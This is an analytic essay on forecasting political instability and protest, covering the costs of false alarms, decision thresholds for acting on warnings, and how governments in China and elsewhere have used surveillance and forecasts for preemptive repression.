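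Contamination is harder to detect than the leakage that affects instability models, because the training data can contain billions of documents and the developer may not publish them. Testing the model only on events after its training ended removes most of the problem, but not all of it. If the model can search the web, it may find a page updated after the event. The questions can also give away the answer. Few people in early August 2025 would have asked whether Nepal's government would fall the next month, so a question about it suggests that something happened. The most reliable test is a live forecast, as in the ViEWS competitions.

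Even a clean test may be a poor measure of how well a model forecasts unrest if few of its questions are about unrest. If 20 of a test's 500 questions are about coups and only one of those coups takes place, the test can't show whether a model can tell a country at risk from a stable one. Testing this skill would require forecasts for every country, repeated every month for several years and compared with simple baselines.

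## What false alarms cost and when a warning is worth acting on

Most warnings of rare events will still be false alarms even if forecasting improves a great deal. Some are still worth acting on, because a cheap precaution can save more than it costs if it occasionally averts a disaster.

### The decision rule

Suppose an aid agency can spend C to prepare for a crisis that would cause a loss of L. If the crisis occurs, the preparation averts a share e of that loss. The table shows what the agency ends up paying.

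| | Crisis occurs | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agency acts | C + (1 − e) × L | C |
| Agency does nothing | L | 0 |

If the probability of the crisis is p, acting costs C + p × (1 − e) × L on average, and doing nothing costs p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × e × L > C

An action that costs $1 million and would avert half of a $40 million loss from unrest is worth taking if the probability of unrest is above 5%.

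Meteorologists have long weighed the cost of acting on a forecast against the loss that acting could prevent. In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) separate this avoidable loss from the loss nobody can prevent, which doesn't affect the decision. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss. This threshold differs between users, so a forecaster who issues only yes-or-no warnings applies one threshold to everybody.

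In the Task Force model's 1995–2004 test, 18 of 251 warnings (7%) came true. At that rate, acting on every warning is worthwhile only if the loss averted in each real crisis is at least about 14 times the cost of acting on one warning. If acting averts only a tenth of the loss, the crisis has to be about 140 times as costly as the action.

The 7% is an average, however. In the riskiest tenth of cases, 11% of warnings came true, so acting on them is worthwhile only if the loss averted is more than about nine times the cost. In the next tenth only about 3% came true, so the ratio must be more than 30. An agency whose action averts a loss 20 times its cost would gain by acting on the whole list, but would gain more by acting only on the riskiest tenth.

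The list doesn't change what an agency should do if its threshold is very low or very high. Instability began in 0.3% of the unflagged cases, so an agency with a threshold below 0.3% should act everywhere. An agency with a threshold above 7% should not act on the list unless it can also see which countries score highest. Zhu and colleagues found that forecasts are most valuable to users whose threshold is close to the base rate. For instability, those are users who can avert losses of about 59 times what they spend.

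### A second screen

A user who needs higher precision can ask analysts to check each warning first. Suppose the analysts confirm 80% of real onsets and 20% of quiet cases, and their errors are independent of the model's.

| | Onsets | Quiet cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the model's warnings | 18 | 233 | 7% | 86% |
| Warnings the analysts confirm | About 14 | About 47 | 24% | 69% |

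The loss averted now needs to be only about four times the cost of acting. But the analysts also rejected about 190 warnings, of which three or four (about 2%) were correct. A user who can avert a loss of more than about 53 times the cost should act on the rejected warnings too, and would be better off without the review.

Jack Goldstone, who worked on the Task Force model, recommended combining it with expert judgement. In *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (2008), he reasoned that if two independent methods are each right 80% of the time, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, so their joint warnings will be correct 96% of the time. This calculation ignores the base rate. When onsets occur in 1.7% of country-years, about 22% of the joint warnings would be correct.

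In practice, reviews are also rarely independent of the model, because analysts draw on the same history and much of the same news. In Goldstone's proposal, they look at state finances, divisions within the elite and the potential for mass mobilisation, which are largely the conditions the model's variables stand in for. He also advised analysts to start by accepting the model's warning for any country in the top tenth, because roughly 90% of those countries had gone on to a crisis. That figure comes from the matched sample, not the full test. If analysts accepted half of the warnings outright and reviewed the rest independently, precision would rise only to about 10%.

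Analysts are most useful when they have information the model lacks. The model consistently and wrongly predicted instability in the Gambia, a poor democracy that stayed stable from 1970 to 1994. Goldstone explains that the country earned a good deal from re-exporting and smuggling goods to its neighbours. An expert who knew this could have rejected the model's warnings for years. Senegal closed the border in 1993, and France halved the value of the neighbouring countries' currency in January 1994. The expert could then have started heeding the warnings before the army seized power that July.

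### The economics of conflict prevention

Mueller and Rauh (2021) made the most detailed attempt to apply the rule to political violence. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* used more than four million newspaper articles and each country's conflict history to forecast outbreaks of armed conflict a month ahead. They assumed that an outbreak costs $100 billion and an intervention costs $1 billion a month, then looked for the threshold that would have minimised total costs between January 2005 and August 2020.

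| | Intervention works one time in four | Intervention works one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold implied by the rule | 4% | 20% |
| Best threshold on past forecasts | 4.7% | About 20% |
| Interventions per month | About 25 | About 10 |
| Savings compared with never intervening | $13 trillion | $1 trillion |

Intervening everywhere would have wasted about 33 interventions for every outbreak. An outbreak followed about 16% of the forecasts' warnings, so intervening only after a warning would have wasted roughly five for each outbreak.

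The savings depend heavily on the assumption that an outbreak costs $100 billion. Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever at least one person dies in armed conflict after a month without such deaths, and almost 90% of their outbreaks begin within two years of the previous conflict. Syria's war was one of the most destructive of the period, and the World Bank put the country's lost GDP at $226 billion from 2011 to 2016, so the typical outbreak must cost far less than $100 billion.

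At 16% precision and a one-in-four success rate, the interventions break even if an average outbreak costs $25 billion. If it costs $10 billion, 25 interventions a month over the whole period would have cost $4.7 trillion and saved about $1.9 trillion. The best threshold for intervening would then be a 40% risk, which is typical of countries that have only just stopped fighting. Small conflicts may also be cheaper to prevent, which would lower the threshold, but data on prevention costs are scarce.

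A later model accounts for the tendency of conflicts to recur. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in countries with it. They argue that officials who want these benefits must accept false alarms.

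The model behind these returns assumes that policies work only 5% of the time, but also that their basic cost is just $3 per person per year. The same paper estimates that improving a government's budget balance by 1.5% of GDP reduces conflict deaths by 9%, and that paying for this with grants would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya. The lowest return would be about $8 per dollar at a cost of $10 per person and about 80 cents at $100, although such grants would have other benefits. In the most pessimistic scenario, which also leaves out lost economic growth, prevention paid for itself in only four of the model's 12 levels of risk. The case for early action is fairly strong where it is cheap, but the headline returns are too uncertain to use in a budget.

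### Who pays for a false alarm

Mediators and peacekeepers can often respond to a warning at little expense. Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014), in *Predicting Local Violence*, forecast which of 242 Liberian communities would have violence in 2012 before collecting data on that year. Their model predicted up to 88% of the violence, but its overall accuracy was 33% to 50%, so it must have flagged more than half of the peaceful communities. A wasted visit takes a patrol perhaps a day, so peacekeepers might accept the false alarms, but a list that includes most communities does little to help them decide where to go.

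Embassies can match their precautions to the risk. A country in the highest-risk fifth has about a 1.2% chance of a coup attempt over three months. Suppose that sending diplomats' families home for those three months costs $500,000 and would avert a $10 million loss if an attempt occurred. That is worth the cost only if the chance of an attempt is above 5%, so the families should stay. If storing fuel and updating contact lists costs $10,000 and would avert a $2 million loss, the threshold is 0.5%, so the embassy should do it.

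An insurer can include the probability of unrest in its price instead of deciding whether to act on a warning. A 2% chance of a $50 million loss adds $1 million to the premium. The insurer expects most countries it covers to stay quiet, so individual false alarms don't hurt it. It loses money if its probabilities are wrong. If it puts the risk at 4% when the true figure is 2%, a competitor can undercut it.

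Suppose a police force in a democracy can deploy 200 extra officers for a day for $100,000, and that they would avert $400,000 in damage and injuries if a protest turned violent. The deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of violence is above 25%. Verisk Maplecroft's data suggest that about 10% of protests turn violent, so even a certain forecast of a protest wouldn't justify the deployment, and the force would need a forecast of violence. Police who stop peaceful people may also have to answer to courts, journalists and voters.

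Governments that arrest people before a protest bear much less of the cost. Suppose a government spends $50,000 to detain 100 people, and preventing the protest is worth $1 million to it. Its threshold for acting is then a 5% chance of protest. If each detainee loses $5,000 in wages, legal fees and suffering, the arrests cost another $500,000, which would raise the threshold to 55% if the government counted it. A government that ignores the detainees' losses will act on warnings that are wrong 19 times in 20, and it may detain people on a huge scale, as China did in Xinjiang. The calculation changes only if the arrests harm the government in some other way, such as by provoking a wave of anger.

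The rule also defines losses from the government's point of view. The protesters, and perhaps most of the public, may see the protest as a benefit. For them, arrests based on a correct warning are harmful too, and a more accurate system wouldn't solve that problem.

### Crying wolf

False alarms may also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs the villagers $60 in lost work, and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep, so they should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if nearly nine in ten alarms are false. In the fable, they stop responding after two or three false alarms.

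If false alarms make people less likely to respond, it can be better to warn less often than the ordinary rule implies. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the threshold for issuing a warning, and forecasts of every probability are equally common. When protection is very cheap, the ordinary rule calls for a warning at almost any probability, but the best threshold in this model is about 58%. Raising the threshold helps much less when events are rare and users are impatient, because such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. The saving is then below 5%.

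Evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants received advice on when to salt roads against ice. They were less likely to follow it when 68% of the warnings were false than when 64% were, though the effect was moderate.

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's share of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. But an earlier study, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found strong evidence that more false alarms in an area led to more deaths and injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter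 notice*. Casualties are probably a better measure than survey answers, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties.

Warnings of instability are false more often than any of these, about 93% of the time for the Task Force model. The same countries also tend to stay on the list, so an official may see a country flagged for ten years without a crisis. With a 7% risk each year, the chance of ten years without a crisis is about 48%, but the official will probably stop paying attention anyway.

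### Warnings that bring no response

Even an accurate warning prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. One Earth Future gave up CoupCast partly for this reason. At a June 2026 conference in Stockholm, researchers and officials were still discussing whether the field was closing the gap between warning and action, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, by Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri, describes a system they built for the UK's foreign ministry that links conflict forecasts to a model of when to intervene.

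Officials also have reasons to wait. According to a World Bank blog post, prevention means spending money in countries still at peace, where the return is less clear and less immediate. *‘If You Only Have a Hammer’*, a study of the model behind the IMF estimates, found that being able to calm a conflict after it starts weakens the incentive to prevent it.

Volcano forecasts show that a sensible policy can look wasteful for a long time. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on past data from five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the forecasts could have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. But at Ruapehu in New Zealand, no eruption hurt anybody during the study period, and by the end the precautions would have cost more than doing nothing. Closing a mountain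 trail protects nearly everybody who would have been on it. Officials have no equally reliable way to prevent an uprising, so e is much smaller and they can tolerate fewer false alarms.

### Prevented events that look like false alarms

Successful prevention lowers a system's measured accuracy and makes single warnings hard to judge. Mueller and Rauh's model put Lesotho at high risk in 2014, when gunfire broke out during an apparent coup attempt. Their source recorded no armed conflict there that year, so the warning counts as a false alarm. It would also count as one if mediators had flown in that week and prevented a conflict.

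Comparing forecasts with outcomes across many cases can help measure how well a policy worked. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues cite research on power-sharing agreements between governments and their opponents. Forecasts made the month before an agreement systematically overestimated violence over the following 12 months, and the estimates suggest that such agreements can cut violence by close to half. However, opponents may sign an agreement because they already want to stop fighting, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway.

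Withholding a random sample of the warnings from officials would avoid this problem, but for rare events the trial would take far too long. Suppose officials act on half of the Task Force model's warnings and that acting prevents a quarter of the crises. Among the warnings they act on, the share followed by a crisis would fall from 7% to about 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 6,000 warnings. The model issues about 25 a year, so the trial would last more than 230 years. A trial would be more practical for everyday protest, since EMBERS sent about 40 warnings a day and could have reached 6,000 in five months.

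Without such trials, anyone who acted on a warning can claim success. If police detain activists and the predicted protest never takes place, the police can credit the arrests and the firm that sold them the forecast can credit its software, while the detainees cannot prove that they would have stayed at home.

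## How governments have acted before protests

Governments were stopping protests in advance long before they could buy forecasts. Researchers use the term preemptive repression for arrests, bans, deployments, censorship or threats that aim to stop a protest before it starts. Most studies of it don't mention statistical forecasts. Officials mostly relied on calendars, police files, news from abroad and lists of names, so a forecasting system would be an improvement only if it added information these sources lack.

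### Anniversaries and nearby wars

The best evidence on timing comes from China. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, studied detentions of dissidents between 1998 and 2014 around focal points. These are dates, such as the 4 June anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, that people can converge on without arranging it because each can expect others to think of the same day. The police can anticipate these dates too.

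Detentions around such dates made up more than 20% of the total. They tended to be shorter than other detentions and to rely less on formal criminal procedure, a pattern Truex calls "catch-and-release". This fits prevention better than punishment, because police who only want an activist off the streets on 4 June can release the activist a week later.

The 20% figure depends on which detentions become known. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) lists Truex's study among those that use the political prisoner database of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. The database relies on human rights groups, which are less likely to hear of a three-day detention than of a ten-year sentence, so the true share could be higher. But these groups may also watch more closely around anniversaries, which would make the recorded share too high.

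Truex's analysis of Tibet suggests that sensitive dates vary by issue or group. Police therefore need local knowledge, rather than statistics, to know which dates matter to whom.

Protesters also know that the police are watching these dates. According to *Focal Moments and Protests in Autocracies* (Carter and Carter, 2020), governments can prepare by jailing activists, deploying security forces or censoring the media, so protesters may be safer choosing another day. Carter and Carter also argue that people need such dates most when it is risky to organise openly. Protests are hard to forecast on anniversaries because more people want to protest but more police are ready to stop them.

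Governments also react to civil wars abroad. Evidence suggests that these wars make rebellion more likely in nearby countries. In *Contagious Rebellion and Preemptive Repression*, Danneman and Ritter (2014) argue that leaders expect this and repress more at home to prevent it. They find that states commit more human rights violations as civil war becomes more common around them.

The Task Force model also uses conflict in neighbouring countries to predict instability, so leaders seem to have responded to one of its main warning signs without needing it. However, the study's account of their motives is inferred from the pattern of repression. A nearby war can also send weapons, fighters and refugees across the border, and some of the extra repression may be a response to unrest that has already begun.

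Other governments seem to respond to their own population statistics. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, by Ritter and Conrad, cites research which found that governments repress more when young people make up an unusually large share of the population, even before any protest. Using the youth share this way is close to making a crude structural forecast, and like the others it is a poor guide to when protests will happen.

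*Undermining Resistance* gives more direct evidence of what police knew, because it uses the confidential records of Guatemala's National Police from 1975 to 1985. Government forces identified new opposition groups by the activities such groups need to get started. Ritter and Conrad give the examples of distributing information, raising money and recruiting. Police who find a group's leaflets or donors have better warning than any news-based model could give, but only about groups they have noticed. Guatemala was fighting a civil war then, so its police may have been unusually active.

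### Prevented protests and the data

Preemptive repression distorts the event data that forecasters use. Suppose 100 groups in each of two countries plan one protest each. The first government prevents none of the protests, and its police break up 60. The second stops 70 in advance, and its police break up 10 of the remaining 30. The second government has acted against 80 groups and the first against 60, but the event data will make the second country look calmer and its police milder.

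Ritter and Conrad argue that this explains why researchers have found little evidence that protest leads to repression, though nearly all of them assume it does. Groups that protest despite earlier repression are unusually determined. A government that has already failed to stop them may repress them again or give in, so the data show no clear pattern.

To test this, Ritter and Conrad used rain, which keeps less committed protesters at home but has no direct effect on the officials who order repression. They first estimated how the number of protests changed with the day's rain, then checked whether these rain-driven changes led to changes in repression. They used daily data for 1,159 African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and for 48 US states from 1974 to 1995.

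The table shows how many more protests the authorities repressed for each additional protest in the same place on the same day.

| Places | Simple comparison | Using rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| All African provinces | 0.23 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| African non-democracies | Not reported | 0.01 (not significant) |
| African democracies | Not reported | 0.27 |
| US states | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In African democracies, 100 extra protests led to about 27 more cases of repression, compared with about one in non-democracies. The margin of error for non-democracies is small enough to rule out anything like 27. Ritter and Conrad expected this pattern because democratic governments suffer more politically for repressing people who have not yet done anything.

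But the study never measures preemptive repression. It uses a country's democracy score as a proxy, so any other difference between democracies and autocracies could explain the result. The rain results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that rain simply keeps people at home. In non-democracies, protest fell with the amount of rain but rose with the day's share of the year's rain, and in democracies both relationships were reversed. In the United States, more rain went with slightly more protest. The study is persuasive about why prevented protests disappear from the data, but its rainfall test is weak evidence of how often governments prevent them.

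In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2022) model preventive repression as making protest less predictable. If a government blocks the protests it expects, the ones that still happen will mostly be those that nobody predicted. To measure preventive repression, they built a database of security alerts, some of which warned of protests in advance.

In the EMBERS team's sample, 78% of protests had been announced. If governments had blocked four in five of the announced protests and none of the others, only 42% of the protests that still took place would have been announced, and a system that searches for announcements would have missed most of them. Low predictability is not clear evidence of repression, though, because organisers may also hide their plans, and few journalists may be there to report them.

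### Digital surveillance in Chinese counties

Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system, to test whether better information leads to more repression. He argues that dictators can't easily tell committed opponents from people who are merely unhappy, so they spend on public services to keep most people content. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

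The first phase of the project, completed in 2005, linked police population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 of China's prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished it by then, and some 280 finished later. Xu compared how police, court and prosecution spending changed in the two groups. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. For that phase, he compared the number of people held for political reasons.

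| Outcome | Estimated effect of surveillance | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | +11.6% | Change compared with other counties |
| Security spending | +6.9% | Same, with comparison counties weighted to match earlier trends |
| Security spending | +3.6% | Allowing for the previous year's spending |
| New political prisoners per county per year | +0.095 | Change compared with other counties |
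| New political prisoners per county per year | +0.084 | Allowing for the previous year's number |

Xu treats 11.6% and 3.6% as the upper and lower limits of the true effect. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, as his theory predicts.

The average county had 0.13 new political prisoners a year, so Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. That is about 60 more people a year across all the pilot counties. A typical county has about 500,000 residents, so the database records about one detention a year for every four million people. It probably misses most of the brief, informal detentions typical of prevention.

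The spending result also rests on only two years of data after the system was finished, and prefectures that finished early may have had more capable police forces that would have won bigger budgets anyway. The result for prisoners is stronger because the cameras arrived in three waves and the two groups of counties had followed almost identical trends beforehand.

By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to avoid surveillance. Another possible reason is that the comparison counties had installed cameras too, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate them to all other counties.

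The closest thing Xu describes to a statistical forecast of protest is software that searches websites and social media for keywords and reports signs of social instability to local police. It resembles the part of EMBERS that counted protest-related words, but Xu gives no figures for its accuracy. Another part of the system alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints about officials to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, and the police send officers to stop the journey. Xu learned this from an interview with one local official in Sichuan in 2015, so the practice may differ elsewhere.

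Police also still depend on people. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations. Surveillance has not ended everyday protest. Freedom House, a US research and advocacy organisation, reported that its China Dissent Monitor had recorded a rise in protests over the previous year. The protesters were mainly workers, home buyers and other consumers or investors with economic grievances. The government may tolerate many of these protests, so the rise doesn't show that surveillance fails against the opponents the government fears most.

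### Facial recognition after unrest

Police in China have also bought facial recognition on a large scale. To test whether unrest led them to buy more, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched GDELT's records of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts awarded to facial-recognition firms.

More unrest in a prefecture in one quarter led to more police contracts in the next. An extra 18 recorded events was associated with about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest. Beraja and colleagues conclude that police bought the technology mainly in response to unrest, not in anticipation of it. Police acting on good forecasts should have bought more beforehand, although a force that expected trouble next week would be more likely to send officers than to start a purchase that takes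 months.

Places with more unrest may also differ in other ways, such as wealth, so the researchers used the weather to isolate changes in unrest that were unrelated to police budgets. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was larger with this method.

They also found that weather which usually leads to unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition technology in earlier quarters. Where police had also bought more cameras, the reduction was at least half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the result isn't explained by some prefectures being richer or better run.

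The size of the reduction is uncertain. In the basic version of the test, the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Weather strongly predicted unrest only when combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day, so the method depends partly on national waves of unrest.

The other weakness is the GDELT data. Only a quarter of the recorded events are protests. The rest are "demands" and "threats", which can be purely verbal, and the audits described earlier found that about half of GDELT's protest records were wrong. Random errors would mostly make the effects harder to detect. The errors would be more serious if police with better technology also became better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues cite research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, which found that Chinese censors generally did not target local unrest. Beraja and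 colleagues also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though censors probably treat these differently.

Beraja and colleagues call AI a technology of prediction, but they use "prediction" broadly enough to include matching a face to a name. They mention police using facial recognition to identify new faces in a protest and to track suspicious people in their daily lives. Neither use requires predicting when or where the next protest will be.

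### Flagging people and forecasting events

An event forecast gives a place, a date and a probability. Police can use it to decide when to act and use the names on the blacklist of petitioners to decide whom to detain, but the forecast and the blacklist are prone to different kinds of error.

The base rate is usually far lower for a system that flags people than for one that flags days, because very few people organise protests. Suppose 50 of a county's 500,000 residents will organise a protest this year. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 5,040 people, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8%, even though its false-alarm rate is much lower than the 20% used in the earlier country-level examples.

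It is also harder to find out how often such a system is wrong. If a forecast names a city and a day and police do nothing, anyone can see whether a protest takes place, but if police detain the 5,040 people, nobody will know which of them would have organised one. The system may also flag people on little evidence that they intend to protest, such as a past complaint or contact with another person on the list.

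Governments that already have a list of their opponents can punish them without predicting who will protest. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004, then spread the list through the bureaucracy with a simple computer program. The earnings of opponents on the list later fell by 5%, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

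The best-known system for flagging people is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used to select people for investigation and detention during the mass internment of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police could detain someone without anyone predicting a particular protest or attack. The scale of detention implies that officials were willing to hold many people who would never have taken part in unrest. Since the government suffered little from its mistakes, it had little reason to measure them.

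### Protest prediction in democracies

Police in democracies risk more by detaining people in advance, but their governments have funded much of the research on forecasting protest. *Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) analysed 53 research papers on predicting unrest from social media, including several on EMBERS, along with 51 other documents such as company websites and reports. Funders included the US Air Force, the Army Research Lab, IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. One government-funded project tried to predict protests in the United States after Donald Trump's election in 2016.

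Most of the papers treated all kinds of protest as a risk and left officials to decide which ones needed a response. One paper suggested that its system could help police to "completely stop such activity". The EMBERS researchers described a gentler use, in which governments respond to a grievance before people protest. Grill objects that protests usually begin after the authorities have refused a demand, so officials already know what people want. This objection is fair for organised campaigns but applies less to cases like Brazil's in 2013, when the scale of the anger surprised the government.

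Police used much simpler tools than those in the research. In a 2016 survey that Grill cites, 89% of US police departments used social media surveillance tools in investigations. Researchers who analyzed the tool used by police in Corvallis, Oregon, found a simple keyword search whose terms had almost nothing to do with the officers' interests. Interviews in 2015 found that British police forces monitoring protests mostly used commercial marketing software.

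Simple tools can still do harm. Police reportedly used products from Geofeedia and MediaSonar to track and arrest Black Lives Matter protesters. Both companies lost access to social media data after the American Civil Liberties Union criticised them. Like the Golden Shield, the software helped police find particular people, and nothing in Grill's account suggests it forecast protests.

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the Department of Homeland Security announced plans for a warning system that would monitor social media for signs of security threats from unrest. Officials did not need a statistical model to know that a crowd was coming that day, because Trump had publicly invited supporters to Washington weeks earlier, but it was harder to predict whether the crowd would turn violent.

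Private companies have similar interests. According to press reports cited by Grill, the supermarket chain Whole Foods scored its stores by their risk of unionisation, using variables such as racial diversity, employee loyalty and calls to a tip line. Prewave, an Austrian company that grew out of a doctoral dissertation, sells alerts about strikes and other supply-chain disruptions. Union drives are legal in the United States and Austria, so a company that acts on such a score would be trying to prevent something its workers have a right to do.

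Grill relies mainly on what researchers and companies wrote about their systems. These documents show what the developers hoped to sell and who paid them, but not how often a forecast led police to stop a protest. Much of this use is secret, so outsiders depend on disclosure rules. In 2021 a leaked draft of the European Union's AI law classed predicting "events of social unrest" as a high-risk use, which would have brought strict transparency requirements. The official proposal published later that year seems to have left this use out.

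## Whether better forecasts would strengthen preemptive repression

Police in China, Guatemala and elsewhere prevented protests using calendars, files and lists of names. Studies that measure what a statistical forecast would have added are hard to find, so any answer relies largely on reasoning, formal models and a few experiments on related technology.

### The case that they would

Few governments can guard every city at once. A forecast of where people will protest would let commanders send officers there in advance. If preventing a protest takes fewer resources than breaking it up, a government with good forecasts should prevent more protests and so face fewer.

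There is some evidence that limited resources hold prevention back. Andirin and colleagues studied how repression changed with the prices of countries' commodity exports, which affect government revenue for reasons unrelated to domestic politics. When export prices improved, prevention increased but suppression of protests under way did not. This suggests that governments would prevent more protests if prevention became cheaper. However, the measure is indirect. It counts a month as preventive if no security alert warned of a protest, which could also mean that nobody wanted to protest. The result still held when the researchers accounted for whether protests took place.

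Governments also seem to face milder foreign reactions when they act before a protest starts. In March 2011, Zimbabwe deployed riot police and arrested organisers before a planned opposition march, and no march took place. The United States only expressed concern. In August 2018, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election, and the United States later imposed new sanctions. Andirin and colleagues found the same pattern across countries: suppressing protests predicted new sanctions, but preventing them did not. However, closing a city centre or shutting down the internet to prevent a protest disrupts business.

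Suppose a hypothetical country has 300 cities and three serious protests a week, and its government can send extra police to 20 cities each week. If it chooses the cities at random, it will cover an average of 0.2 protests a week. If it uses a forecast and half of the protests occur in the 20 highest-ranked cities, it will cover 1.5. If a better forecast raises that share to 80%, it will cover 2.4. The number of deployments per protest covered falls from 100 with random choice to about 13 with the first forecast and about eight with the second.

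The benefit depends on how many police the government has. The table extends the example to police forces of other sizes, assuming that each forecast's scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the two forecasts would have AUCs of about 0.86 and 0.96.

| Cities police can cover | Protests covered: random posting | Weaker forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.65 |
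| 20 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| 150 | 1.50 | 2.81 | 2.97 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Police cover 0.9 more protests a week with the better forecast than with the weaker one if they can reach 20 cities, but only 0.16 more if they can reach half of the country and no additional protests if they can reach every city.

Comparing forecasts with random posting also overstates their value, because police already know which cities have frequent protests. If sending officers to the 20 cities with the most past protests would cover 1.3 protests a week, the weaker forecast would add only 0.2 and the better one 1.1. Existing systems are probably closer to the weaker forecast. In Bolivia, a model that used only past roadblocks ranked days better than one that used news, and the EMBERS model that repeated recent patterns performed as well as those that used tweets and news.

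Covering a protest doesn't always prevent it. If officers stop half of the protests they cover, the better forecast prevents 1.2 of the three. A government that can fly a reserve force to any city within hours needs a forecast less, because without one it would miss only the first few hours of each protest.

### What formal models predict

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a government and an opposition group that each choose how much effort to make without seeing the other's choice. The government puts effort r into prevention, which stops the group with probability S(r). The group puts effort p into organising. If prevention fails, the group brings down the government with probability G(p). The chance that the government falls is therefore

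(1 − S(r)) × G(p)

Better technology makes both organising and prevention easier, because the phones that help people organise also help police track them. In Dragu and Lupu's model, the government always responds with more prevention, both because prevention is easier and because it expects the opposition to find organising easier. The opposition may organise more or less, because organising is easier but more likely to fail.

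In the simplest version of the model, S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and the two sides' costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The solution is r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²). The table shows the result for several values of t. The last column shows what happens if technology lowers only the government's costs and the opposition's costs stay at their t = 1 level.

| Technology (t) | Prevention succeeds | Opposition wins if not stopped | Government falls | Government falls if only its costs change |
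|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% | 64% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% | 11% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% | 6% |

When technology helps both sides, the government's risk of falling first rises and then declines as the technology improves. A forecasting system that only the police can use fits the last column better, where every improvement makes the government safer. For example, halving the cost of prevention (t = 2 instead of 1) cuts the risk from 25% to 11%.

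The model gives a reason to worry about better forecasts, but it assumes the main point in dispute, that technology lets governments prevent protests with fewer resources. It also leaves out false alarms and public anger at mistaken arrests. The police example supports the assumption for countries with scarce police, because the better forecast requires over a third fewer deployments for each protest covered.

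Rulers also rely on others to carry out prevention. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model a ruler whose security agents can enrich themselves in two ways. They can use political influence to take a share of the ruler's gains from power, or they can be corrupt in ways that don't reduce those gains. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive when political influence is the agents' only option, because opportunities for corruption distort their incentives to prevent threats.

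The model suggests that an accurate warning is less useful if the officers who receive it have other priorities, though it doesn't include forecasts. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a working paper, adds that some agents know better than their superiors which protests repression can't control, and can use this knowledge to defy orders. A forecast sent directly to the ruler could reduce their advantage if it didn't rely on data from those agents.

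In *Preemptive Repression*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2019) model how protesters respond to security checks. In the model, a small group of dissidents can set off a protest only if every member takes part. Security forces check people at random and stop anyone they catch preparing, but each dissident can invest in countermeasures that make the checks useless. More checks make protest less likely when its benefits are large, because they discourage dissidents from investing in countermeasures, but more likely when its benefits are small.

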